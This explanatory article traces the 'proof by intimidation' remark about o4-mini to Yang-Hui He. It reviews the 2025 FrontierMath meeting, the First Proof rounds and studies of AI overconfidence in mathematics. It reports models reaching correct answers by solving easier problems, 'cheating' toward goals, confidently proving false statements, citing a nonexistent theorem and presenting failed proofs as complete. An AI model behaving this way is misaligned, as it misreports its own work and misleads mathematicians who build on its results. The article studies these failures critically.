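# Ken Ono and the warning that AI offers "proof by intimidation" in mathematics

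## Who said that AI had mastered "proof by intimidation"?

The mathematician Yang-Hui He said that o4-mini, a language model from OpenAI, had mastered "proof by intimidation", though readers can easily credit the remark to Ken Ono. The phrase is an old mathematicians' joke for an argument that people accept because of its author's authority or manner, without checking the steps. He was one of about thirty mathematicians who met in Berkeley, California, in May 2025 and spent a weekend trying to write problems that the model could not solve. Ono, a judge at the meeting, reportedly shared the worry that people would trust the model's answers too readily.

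The quotation comes from *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, a 2025 Scientific American article by the science writer Lyndie Chiou. Chiou reports that Ono and He both feared people would trust o4-mini's results too much. She then quotes a remark that lists proof by induction, proof by contradiction and proof by intimidation, and attributes it with the words "He says". Here "He" is the surname, because it is capitalized after a comma in the middle of a sentence, where a pronoun would be lowercase. A reader who has lost track of the surname will probably think it refers to Ono, whom Chiou quotes far more often. According to He, people get scared when somebody speaks with enough authority, and o4-mini "says everything with so much confidence".

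Later versions have not cleared this up. Live Science's *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting* is a reprint of Chiou's article and keeps "He says" unchanged. In February 2026, the phrase appeared in the headline of Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, in which Kit Yates wrote that Ono had acknowledged that the model might be giving convincing but potentially incorrect answers. Readers may well attribute the phrase to Ono as a result. Chiou's article doesn't support that reading, because it paraphrases both men as sharing the worry but attributes the joke only to He.

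Ono is a number theorist who held a chair at the University of Virginia in 2025. He also worked as a freelance consultant for Epoch AI, the non-profit that organised the meeting, and has since joined Axiom Math, a company that builds software for checking proofs. Yang-Hui He, a fellow of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, works on algebraic geometry and string theory and was an early user of AI in mathematics.

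### What o4-mini had to do

Mathematicians mostly publish informal proofs, which are written in ordinary mathematical prose and checked by human readers. Yang-Hui He's joke is about that checking failing. At Berkeley, though, nobody was grading o4-mini on its proofs.

o4-mini is a reasoning model, a language model trained to write out long intermediate work before it answers. OpenAI (2025) released it in April of that year as part of a series "trained to think for longer before responding". The intermediate work that such a model displays is its reasoning trace, and the mathematicians could read these traces on screen. What counted for the score was the last line. The meeting's purpose was to finish FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard, unpublished problems, which is a final-answer benchmark: a test that marks only the answer, such as a number, and ignores the argument behind it.

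According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run programs before submitting a short piece of Python code that returns its answer, often an integer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. The instructions tell the model to explain its reasoning before submitting, but the explanation does not affect the mark.

FrontierMath began in 2024 with about 300 problems in three tiers, from undergraduate to research level, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them. By April 2025, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician on the project, had found that o4-mini could solve around 20 percent. Epoch therefore commissioned a harder Tier 4 of 50 problems, and the Berkeley weekend was meant to get the last of them written quickly.

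OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI was slow to disclose it. Financial Times' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025) reports that Epoch apologised in January 2025 for the omission, which had led to suspicions that OpenAI's models had an advantage. Epoch acknowledged the funding on the symposium's website and said that OpenAI had access to the problems, except for a held-out set. According to Epoch's later post, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in Epoch's private set, along with their solutions. The model in that post solved 25 percent of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not. If access had helped, one would expect the opposite, though with so few problems the gap could be chance.

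### The weekend of 17 and 18 May

Epoch AI's public announcement, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, gave the dates, city and aim, and named five judges, with Ono responsible for number theory. Participants worked in groups by field. Aravind Asok, a mathematician who took part, gives the fullest description of their instructions in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (2025). He explains that every problem needed a definite answer that a computer could check. It also had to be "guessproof", so that anyone who found the answer had very probably reasoned through the mathematics. If a solution needed heavy computation, the problem's author had to supply scripts that ran in under an hour on standard hardware.

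Accounts of the payments differ. Scientific American reported a reward of $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve. Asok mentions a $1,500 stipend for attending, plus travel and lodging. The Financial Times reported that Yang-Hui He flew home $1,500 richer "after dreaming up a problem that stumped the AI", which makes the sum sound like a prize. But it matches Asok's stipend, so it was probably the fee for attending, separate from the $7,500 reward.

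On the Saturday night Ono gave the model a problem of his own, which he described to Scientific American as an open question in number theory at a good PhD level. o4-mini spent about two minutes on the literature, then wrote that it would try a simpler "toy" version first. After roughly ten minutes in all it produced a correct solution, adding that it needed no citation because it had computed "the mystery number" itself. Early on Sunday Ono messaged the other participants on Signal. He told the magazine that he had never seen such reasoning in a model before, and said, "That's frightening."

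Ono's first alarm, then, was about the AI's ability. The answer that frightened him was right, whereas He's joke is about an answer that sounds right and may be wrong. The participants were supposed to write problems that they could solve themselves, which seems to conflict with the word "open"; perhaps Ono meant that nobody had published a solution. Ono watched the reasoning appear, but Chiou does not report whether anyone later checked it line by line.

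In other traces, Asok saw that o4-mini sometimes reached a correct answer only because it had solved a much simpler problem that happened to have the same answer. In an exam, Asok writes, this would be "getting the right answer for the wrong reason" and would earn a failing grade.

Asok wrote with input from five other mathematicians, including Ravi Vakil, who was also a judge at Berkeley. Their account is much more restrained than the press coverage. They deny that the meeting was secret in any dramatic sense, since the organisers had advertised it on social media and the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems. It was certainly a closed event, though, as Yang-Hui He recalled needing a security card to visit the toilets. The mathematicians also think it is an exaggeration to call reasoning models "faster" or "better" than professional mathematicians, since calculators have long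 been faster at addition.

They report that the models were good at searching the literature, writing useful code and applying standard methods in combinatorics. The models failed on problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even with hints. Participants in geometry and topology saw no aptitude for geometric reasoning; the models could not, for instance, draw a knot diagram and manipulate it. In algebraic geometry, restating a problem in the language of commutative rings could change the model's response, although human specialists move easily between the two languages. Asok also takes the joke about intimidation seriously, as a description of how mathematicians already treat each other's bold claims.

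The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Scientific American also reports that the group found ten problems that o4-mini could not solve, and Asok acknowledges that the participants were impressed. Asok's account is the more reliable one on how the model got its answers, because it draws on several fields and on the traces. Some press coverage was careless. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* (2025) says that OpenAI organised the meeting, and it repeats Ono's praise, which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London found far-fetched.

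### The scores since then

Asok urged caution in extrapolating from o4-mini to the research ability of later models. Progress on FrontierMath, at least, was very fast. o4-mini scored 20 percent, and OpenAI has since withdrawn it from ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Epoch's figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was 87 percent on the first three tiers in June 2026.

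Scores on Tier 4 started lower and have risen further. In July 2025 the best score was o4-mini's 6.3 percent, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI reported 98 percent in *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch now considers Tier 4 saturated because at least one model has solved each problem in it, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位 in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

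Two details in the same article bear on He's worry. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems, relying on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. A benchmark that checks only final answers gives such solutions full marks. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while GPT-6 Astra's solution came close to his own.

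In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems. Epoch used two AI models to flag suspicious ones, and mathematicians then reviewed the set again.

Epoch has since built a test that requires proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires a full solution to each in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent and four other models scored zero. The drop from 98 percent can't be attributed to the difficulty of writing proofs alone, since nobody had solved these problems, but it shows that a final-answer score is a poor measure of a model's ability to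 produce new proofs.

### What Ono has said himself

Chiou quotes no words of Ono's about excessive trust. The nearest things are in two interviews, eleven months apart.

The first is Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, filmed at the meeting in May 2025. Ono says that he has been there for only five or six hours, so the interview probably came before his Saturday-night problem. One of his worries is that a person can ask the model the same question five times and get five completely different transcripts. Five years earlier, he would have said that a computer given a fixed input always carries out the same procedure. When that is no longer true and nobody knows why, he says, "then we should be worried". A confident transcript is one of many that the model might have produced, and the others may disagree with it.

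Ono also defends hallucination, the usual word for a language model's inventions. Mathematicians hallucinate too, he says, whenever they guess at something beyond the literature, and perhaps nine in ten of those guesses are worthless. The skill lies in recognising which ones are false, and "AI isn't always great at that." Of Ono's statements from the meeting, this comes closest to He's warning, but Ono is discussing how well a model judges its own ideas and doesn't mention how a confident manner affects the reader. The interview is hopeful overall. Ono calls himself an optimist, expects AI to become a "copilot" for mathematicians, and wants careful attention to guardrails.

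The second interview, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), was published on 29 April 2026. Looking back on Berkeley, Ono said that the model "might not get the right answer, but it said the right things" and knew the right papers. He meant this mainly as praise, since he added that a beginning graduate student would need months to reach that level of conversation, but out of context it could pass for a definition of proof by intimidation. He also said that he had been depressed in June and July 2025 because his life's work seemed "accessible with just a few keystrokes". He was fairly relaxed about errors, saying that language models hallucinate but "I can check their work." An expert in the field can say that, but much of the worry about trust concerns people who cannot or do not check.

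Ono's later recollections need some care. By April 2026 he worked for Axiom Math and held shares in it, and he told Physics Today that he had gone to Berkeley very sceptical that AI could be useful for mathematical research. Yet in the interview filmed at the meeting, he said that he already used it in his own research, to fill gaps in his reading and increasingly "as a discovery tool". His account of changing his mind seems to have become more dramatic over time. YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine* summarises another 2026 interview, in which Ono recalled struggling to write questions that ChatGPT would get wrong. He also said that knowledge has become cheap, while using and verifying it "has become expensive".

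### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "proof by intimidation" is decades older than language models. Mathematicians use it, mostly in good humour, when a lecturer or author covers a hard step with "clearly" or "it is trivial". In his 1997 book *Indiscrete Thoughts*, Gian-Carlo Rota credits it to Mark Kac, who was describing the lectures of the probability theorist William Feller. By Rota's account, Feller took offence when a listener pointed out a glaring mistake. He went red, raised his voice, often to a shout, and had reportedly asked objectors to leave the room. Rota also wrote that Feller's listeners felt they were sharing in "some wondrous secret", which often vanished as they left the class.

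## Why might mathematicians accept a confident AI answer without checking it?

Feller's listeners had little time to check one step before the next arrived. Readers of a written proof have more time, but checking is still slow. According to *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, it is "surprisingly difficult" to establish whether an argument is a proof, and mathematicians know that the published literature contains many mistakes. They therefore have to choose what to check closely, and they choose partly by signs such as the author's reputation and the quality of the writing. AI can now easily produce some of those signs, whether or not the proof is right.

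### How mathematicians decide what to check

Journals openly limit which papers they check in full. Drawing on 95 interviews with editors and publishers, Christian Greiffenhagen of the Hong Kong Polytechnic University describes how top mathematics journals first ask senior experts for a quick opinion on a paper's importance. The journals send the paper for full review, mainly to check correctness, only if that opinion is favourable.

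Individual readers take shortcuts as well. Inglis and Alcock (2018) cite a large survey in which 92 percent of mathematicians agreed that they commonly start reading a proof in a respected journal by skimming it for the main ideas. They may read it closely later, but even a close reading may not settle whether a proof is valid. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid.

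An author's name can make a mathematical argument more persuasive. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, ran three experiments with undergraduates and research mathematicians. In some situations, both groups found an argument more persuasive when it carried an expert's name than when it was anonymous. They concluded that the name matters only if the reader is already unsure about the argument. Most readers are unsure about a long proof in an unfamiliar field, so reputation probably has the most influence when a proof is hardest to check.

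Asok describes the same habit in a footnote about proof by intimidation. When somebody of sufficient status boldly claims to have solved a problem and mentions techniques that sound relevant, he writes, mathematicians tend to give that person the benefit of the doubt. They often accept the solution without checking it in detail. Such solutions routinely break down later, for example because the author never properly explained a subtle step.

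Asok thinks this helps to explain how the Berkeley participants saw o4-mini's answers. The model wrote boldly and used the right keywords, but it had no career or reputation behind it, though hearsay may have given it a reputation. Stories of problems it had "solved" spread between the groups, creating what Asok calls "a kind of echo effect". A participant who had heard such a story had some reason to trust the model's next answer, even without having read the solution.

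The quality of the writing used to help readers judge a proof, too. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and emphasise the wrong things. A reader could often spot a hopeless proof from its first page. "But AI has broken that signal," Tao said. He added that AI is much better at sounding right than at being right, so its arguments look convincing whether or not they are correct.

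*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues in economic terms that polished prose used to be some evidence of competence because it took education and editing. Language models now let people produce it with almost no effort, so it is much weaker evidence, but people still trust it out of habit. According to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), readers also used to presume that whoever wrote a paper had engaged with its mathematics, and AI authorship undermines that presumption even when the results are correct.

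### Right answers for wrong reasons

Readers also treat a correct final answer as a sign that they can trust the work, but at Berkeley o4-mini sometimes reached one by solving an easier problem. Tao told Live Science that if you give AIs a goal, "they will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal". Such shortcuts are likely when the goal is a number, because any method that produces the number counts as success.

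Ono uses a false proof in his teaching to show how a bad argument can lead to a correct answer. He told Epoch AI in an interview that he warns students in an introductory course on proofs that he will spend one class talking "garbage". Their homework is to find everything he got wrong. The example below is adapted from his.

Doubling every term of the sum S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... gives 2S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is 2 + S. Subtracting S from both sides gives S = 2, which is correct.

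Now take T = 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ... Doubling every term gives 2T = 2 + 4 + 8 + ..., which is T without its first term, so 2T = T − 1. Subtracting T from both sides gives T = −1, which is absurd for a sum of positive numbers.

The algebra looks the same in both cases. The subtraction is valid only if the sum is a finite number, and neither argument states this assumption. It holds for S because the first n terms add up to 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which gets as close to 2 as you like as n grows. It fails for T because the first n terms add up to 2ⁿ − 1, which grows without limit.

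The argument for S would get full marks on a benchmark that checks only final answers. The benchmark would reject the argument for T, but only because somebody already knows that −1 is wrong. In research, nobody knows the answer in advance, and a wrong result is seldom as obvious as a negative sum of positive numbers. Ono's students also have an advantage over most readers of AI output because he has told them there are mistakes to find.

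Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, measured how often models reach the right answer without a valid argument. They took competition problems with definite answers, kept only the solutions with the right answer, and had human judges grade the reasoning. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8 percent when the proof also had to be correct, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30 percent. Two models with similar final-answer benchmark scores could therefore differ a lot in how far a reader should trust their arguments.

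### Does a model's confidence track its correctness?

In early 2025, a language model's confidence was hardly a sign that its proof was correct. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), judges graded language models' proofs for that year's USA Math Olympiad, a competition for school students. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they have failed. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial", the habit mocked in the old joke about "proof by intimidation".

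Other researchers have since asked models to prove false statements. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, built 504 such statements from 2025 competition problems. A language model altered each problem into a plausible but false statement, and an olympiad medallist refined the results. GPT-5, the best of the ten models tested, produced a "proof" for 29 percent of them. The Berkeley model, o4-mini, did so for 47 percent.

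GPT-5 was more likely to "prove" a false statement when the original problem was too hard for it. On the proof problems, it did so for 47.7 percent of the false statements when it could not solve the original problem, compared with 21.5 percent when it could. The problems it cannot solve are also where a user most needs a warning.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes a research-level version of the test, with 87 false statements made by altering claims in the abstracts of recent papers. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it cannot prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 came second with 38 percent, and many models scored under 20 percent. The improvement between two successive OpenAI models suggests that models can quickly get better at this, but GPT-5.5 still offered proofs of more than a quarter of the false statements.

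These tests measure deference to the user as well as confidence, because asking for a proof implies that the statement is true. Two later studies instead asked models to rate their confidence numerically.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of resolving. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7 percent, which would have meant about 54 solutions, but it found nine. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of the problem as a full proof.

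Its estimates were still useful for ranking. Across pairs of one conjecture that it solved and one that it didn't, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71 percent of the time. The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because the model chose the problems that it rated most highly, which favours overestimates. The model also made its forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure its confidence in finished proofs.

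*TCSAlgBench* (2026) comes closer to that. On 398 challenges in theoretical computer science, models stated their confidence while writing each proof, and an external verifier then accepted or rejected the proof. The verifier accepted between 12 and 18 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's proofs, depending on the model's settings, and the model's stated confidence was typically off by about 4 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5.5's was off by 17 to 19 points. Claude Opus 4.8's was off by less than 3, but the verifier accepted only about 2 percent of its proofs, so it could have achieved that by stating low confidence in every proof.

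The newest of these models can therefore give a fairly informative confidence percentage when asked. But their ordinary answers usually don't include one, and these results don't show whether the wording is more hesitant when the percentage would be lower.

### Do readers miss errors in confident text?

The experiment closest to Yang-Hui He's joke varied the tone of AI explanations separately from their errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one AI judgement about a moral scenario, with step-by-step reasoning. They planted errors in most of the explanations and wrote each explanation in a hedged, neutral or confident tone. The confident ones used phrases such as "without doubt".

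Readers reported an error in 50.4 percent of the hedged explanations, 47.0 percent of the neutral ones and 40.5 percent of the confident ones. These figures appear to include explanations with no planted error, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But confidence had the strongest effect when the explanation left out a necessary step. Readers caught only 39 percent of these omissions, compared with 69 percent of contradictions. The argument that T = −1 has this kind of gap, since nothing in it looks inconsistent until the last line.

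Moral judgements have no agreed answers, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with agreed answers, on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

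When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an assistant that was always right far more often than one that was always wrong (67 percent of the time versus 21 percent). Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38 percent. Research mathematics rarely offers such quick feedback, because nobody can look up the answer to an open problem.

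A third experiment involved teaching mathematics. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), Tiffany Li and her collaborators gave 177 learners a chatbot for introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. The learners had an online textbook, a search engine and a small bonus for reporting problems. On average, they had about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25 to 30 percent of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66 percent for those whose chatbot made none. Li thinks the chatbot's eloquence and confidence encouraged trust, though the experiment did not vary its tone.

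None of these experiments tested mathematicians. No published study seems to have measured whether research mathematicians miss more errors when an AI proof sounds confident. The 2009 experiments on authority did include mathematicians, but they tested the effect of human names, not of AI.

The Open Proof Corpus gives some idea of how accurately trained readers check proofs when that is their job. Its 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. When two of them graded the same AI proof, they agreed 90.4 percent of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each judge was wrong about 5 percent of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The estimate assumes that judges err independently, so it would be too low if both judges tended to miss the same well-hidden gaps.

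### Didn't the experts at Berkeley catch the faults?

They caught some by reading the reasoning traces, which is good evidence that experts can see through fluent AI mathematics. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the participants wanted the model to fail and were supposed to know the answers already. Someone who asks a model to prove a lemma for a paper hopes it will succeed and has no solution to compare its proof with.

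Even at Berkeley, not everyone read closely. Asok wonders how much the models' fluent language affected the participants' sense that the answers were coherent, since a text can "look about right" to someone who only skims it. The echo effect also occurred among these experts.

A better objection is that mathematicians may distrust AI more than they distrust each other. Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he is more suspicious of an AI argument than of one from a colleague whose work he knows. Programmers seem to agree. In a survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9 percent of software reviewers gave AI-written code changes less initial trust than human ones, and 10.9 percent gave them more.

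This makes blind acceptance less likely, at least among people who know they are reading AI output, but they may still miss errors. In Park's experiment, a confident tone made readers report fewer errors without changing how much they said they trusted the model, so people can distrust a model and still not read its output carefully. Idrissi himself says that polish can make a gap harder to notice. He worries most about an extra hypothesis that slips in, or a theorem applied where it does not hold, surrounded by a great deal of sensible mathematics.

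His routine is to give a promising argument to two or three other models, ask them what is wrong with it, and then read it critically himself. He doesn't count the models' agreement as confirmation, because their errors are not independent. Checking each argument this way takes time, and Live Science reports that mathematicians are beginning to worry that AI will spam them with convincing but flawed proofs.

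## How often has AI mathematics been wrong or overstated?

Nobody has a reliable overall error rate for AI mathematics. The best-controlled figure comes from June 2026, when expert referees failed 22 of 39 AI answers to research problems. The leading systems did better on a similar test in October. Some complaints about AI mathematics concern false proofs presented as true, while others concern correct mathematics that a company or user oversells, or correct results written so badly that few people can judge them.

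### False proofs presented as true

Most of the evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on problems that they have solved but not yet published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten such problems in *First Proof*, mostly lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones) from their own research, and gave the public about a week to try them. Nobody formally graded the answers.

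Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that the organisers had first tried the ten problems on AI models themselves. The models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct. Howlett described most of the public's submissions as "very convincing nonsense".

AI companies did better, using stronger internal models and some human help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten answers had a high chance of being correct. Within a week OpenAI withdrew that verdict on problem 2. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company came to believe this answer was incorrect after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI stood by the other five. It also acknowledged that staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and had picked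 the best of several attempts for some problems.

Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) credits Google with six correct answers. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, said AI had solved about six to eight of the ten problems overall (Johnson, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). The organisers could give only a range, partly because some answers were nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

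The organisers controlled the second round much more tightly. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human input during the run. Thirty expert referees graded the anonymised answers, with two or three assigned to each. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer.

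| System | Answers | Passed | Failed | Failed answers that admitted being incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

The last column counts the answers whose admissions appear in the editors' summaries. By that count, 17 of the 22 failures came without a clear warning to the reader. A few of those 17 were not exactly confident false proofs. One answer seemed to indicate that its argument had gone wrong, and another proved a weaker theorem than requested. Technical faults also corrupted parts of Momus's run. The absence of admissions in ChatGPT's answers may be partly because its prompt, supplied by OpenAI, told it not to return "until a complete proof is achieved".

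ChatGPT gave a false proof for a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT. It quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to one of Guth's earlier papers, which contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, and anyone who looked up the reference could have too.

The other failure was in probability. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but it cited a known result as if the result held everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows for negligible exceptions, and those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

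The referees repeatedly noticed answers that gave routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments", as in the old joke about proof by intimidation.

First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks for the third round, in October 2026, so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly, and ProofCouncil, now running on newer models, got nine right. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, made major errors in every answer it submitted. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. AI systems can evidently withhold a doubtful proof, at least when their designers have a reason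 to make them.

The improvement since June is probably real, but its size is uncertain. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because the problems and the marking changed. A "correct" answer in October could still contain minor errors.

### Why three withdrawals out of 722 are not an error rate

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that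 he suspected people would find more errors.

Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, or 0.4 percent, but this counts only fatal errors found within a day, in papers that hardly anyone had read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release, and any serious errors are probably concentrated in that half. The three withdrawals also stem from a single mistake, so they could equally count as one failure.

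Another problem is that OpenAI chose what to release. Its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the company has not published the model's output on the other 3,600 or so. The withdrawal rate would be the same whether the model reported no solution to most of those problems or produced thousands of false proofs that OpenAI filtered out.

Another check of the same release gave a very different figure, finding a nontrivial mistake in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints it examined. It used OSVerify, a program that Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, helped to develop. In it, one AI agent proposes possible errors in a paper and another judges whether they are real. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after revision.

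The 100 percent figure isn't the error rate either, because eleven papers on central problems are not a random sample. The two figures also measure different things, since OSVerify counts mistakes that an author can repair. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes such repairs as normal in frontier mathematics.

### When people oversell a result

The best-known case of overclaiming involved a literature search rather than a false proof. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. The model had found the ten solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues these problems, objected that Weil had badly misrepresented what happened. The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil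 deleted the post.

GPT-5's literature search was useful, because solutions to old problems can be hard to find. A person made the false claim, and OpenAI's name made it more persuasive. The company's name worked more like an expert's reputation than like the confident tone that Yang-Hui He noticed in o4-mini.

Confusion about which results were new continued on a smaller scale. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, but Liu notes that one of the problems had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

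More recent disputes have been about credit and importance. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results, each with a machine-checked proof. Howlett reported the backlash in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Machine checking can't show where a proof's ideas came from, and according to Liu, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work.

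In September OpenAI announced that a swarm of AI agents had found a singularity, a point where solutions break down, in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In the Quanta Magazine column *Transformation*, Kakaes described this as resolving one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Liu disagrees, because OpenAI's proof adds an external force to the equations. The official problem allows a counterexample with a suitably smooth force, so Kakaes's description is defensible. But many mathematicians care most about the case without a force, which was still open at the time.

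In its October totals, OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions in special cases for another 27 percent, according to Leech and colleagues. Even if every proof is right, it would be an exaggeration to say that AI had solved 372 open problems.

### Correct results that few people can read

In 1947 the mathematician Heinz Hopf asked which spheres have a complex structure. Roughly, this is a way to divide a sphere into patches and label the points of each patch with complex numbers, so that the labels fit together well where patches meet. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has one. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled out complex structures on spheres of every even dimension except two and six.

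On 23 August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on social media that the six-dimensional sphere has one too. He attached a paper of about 100 pages, written with Anthropic's model Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford geometer and one of First Proof's organisers, told Kakaes that the paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Alpöge accepted the criticism and said he had been too excited to take the time to explain the result clearly.

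The result has held up. Philip Engel of the University of Illinois Chicago wrote a clearer account of the argument and did enough of the computations to convince himself. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI then proved a version of the statement in Lean, so the existence of the structure now counts as proved. But Abouzaid said that mathematicians had only just begun to digest Alpöge's argument and relate it to the formal proof, and Liu reported in November that experts were still scrutinising the construction.

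Other correct AI proofs have the same fault. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper "impossible to read" without help from AI. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her in his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). In the third round of First Proof, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers.

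Bad writing can have the same effect as the fluent text that worried He. A reader who can't follow 100 pages has to either wait for somebody else to check them or accept the result because Anthropic announced it.

### What mathematicians object to

By mid-June 2026, more than 2,300 people had signed the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics, which is largely a protest against overselling. Tangermann reports in *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI* that the declaration says technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advises policymakers to consult experts, including mathematicians, rather than rely on press releases.

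One signatory, Leslie Ann Goldberg, came much closer to He's warning in her own statement. Goldberg, who heads Oxford's computer science department, said that AI can produce "plausible but unreliable (or even incorrect) arguments" that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. She considers this serious because mathematicians almost always build on earlier results and need to know that those results are right.

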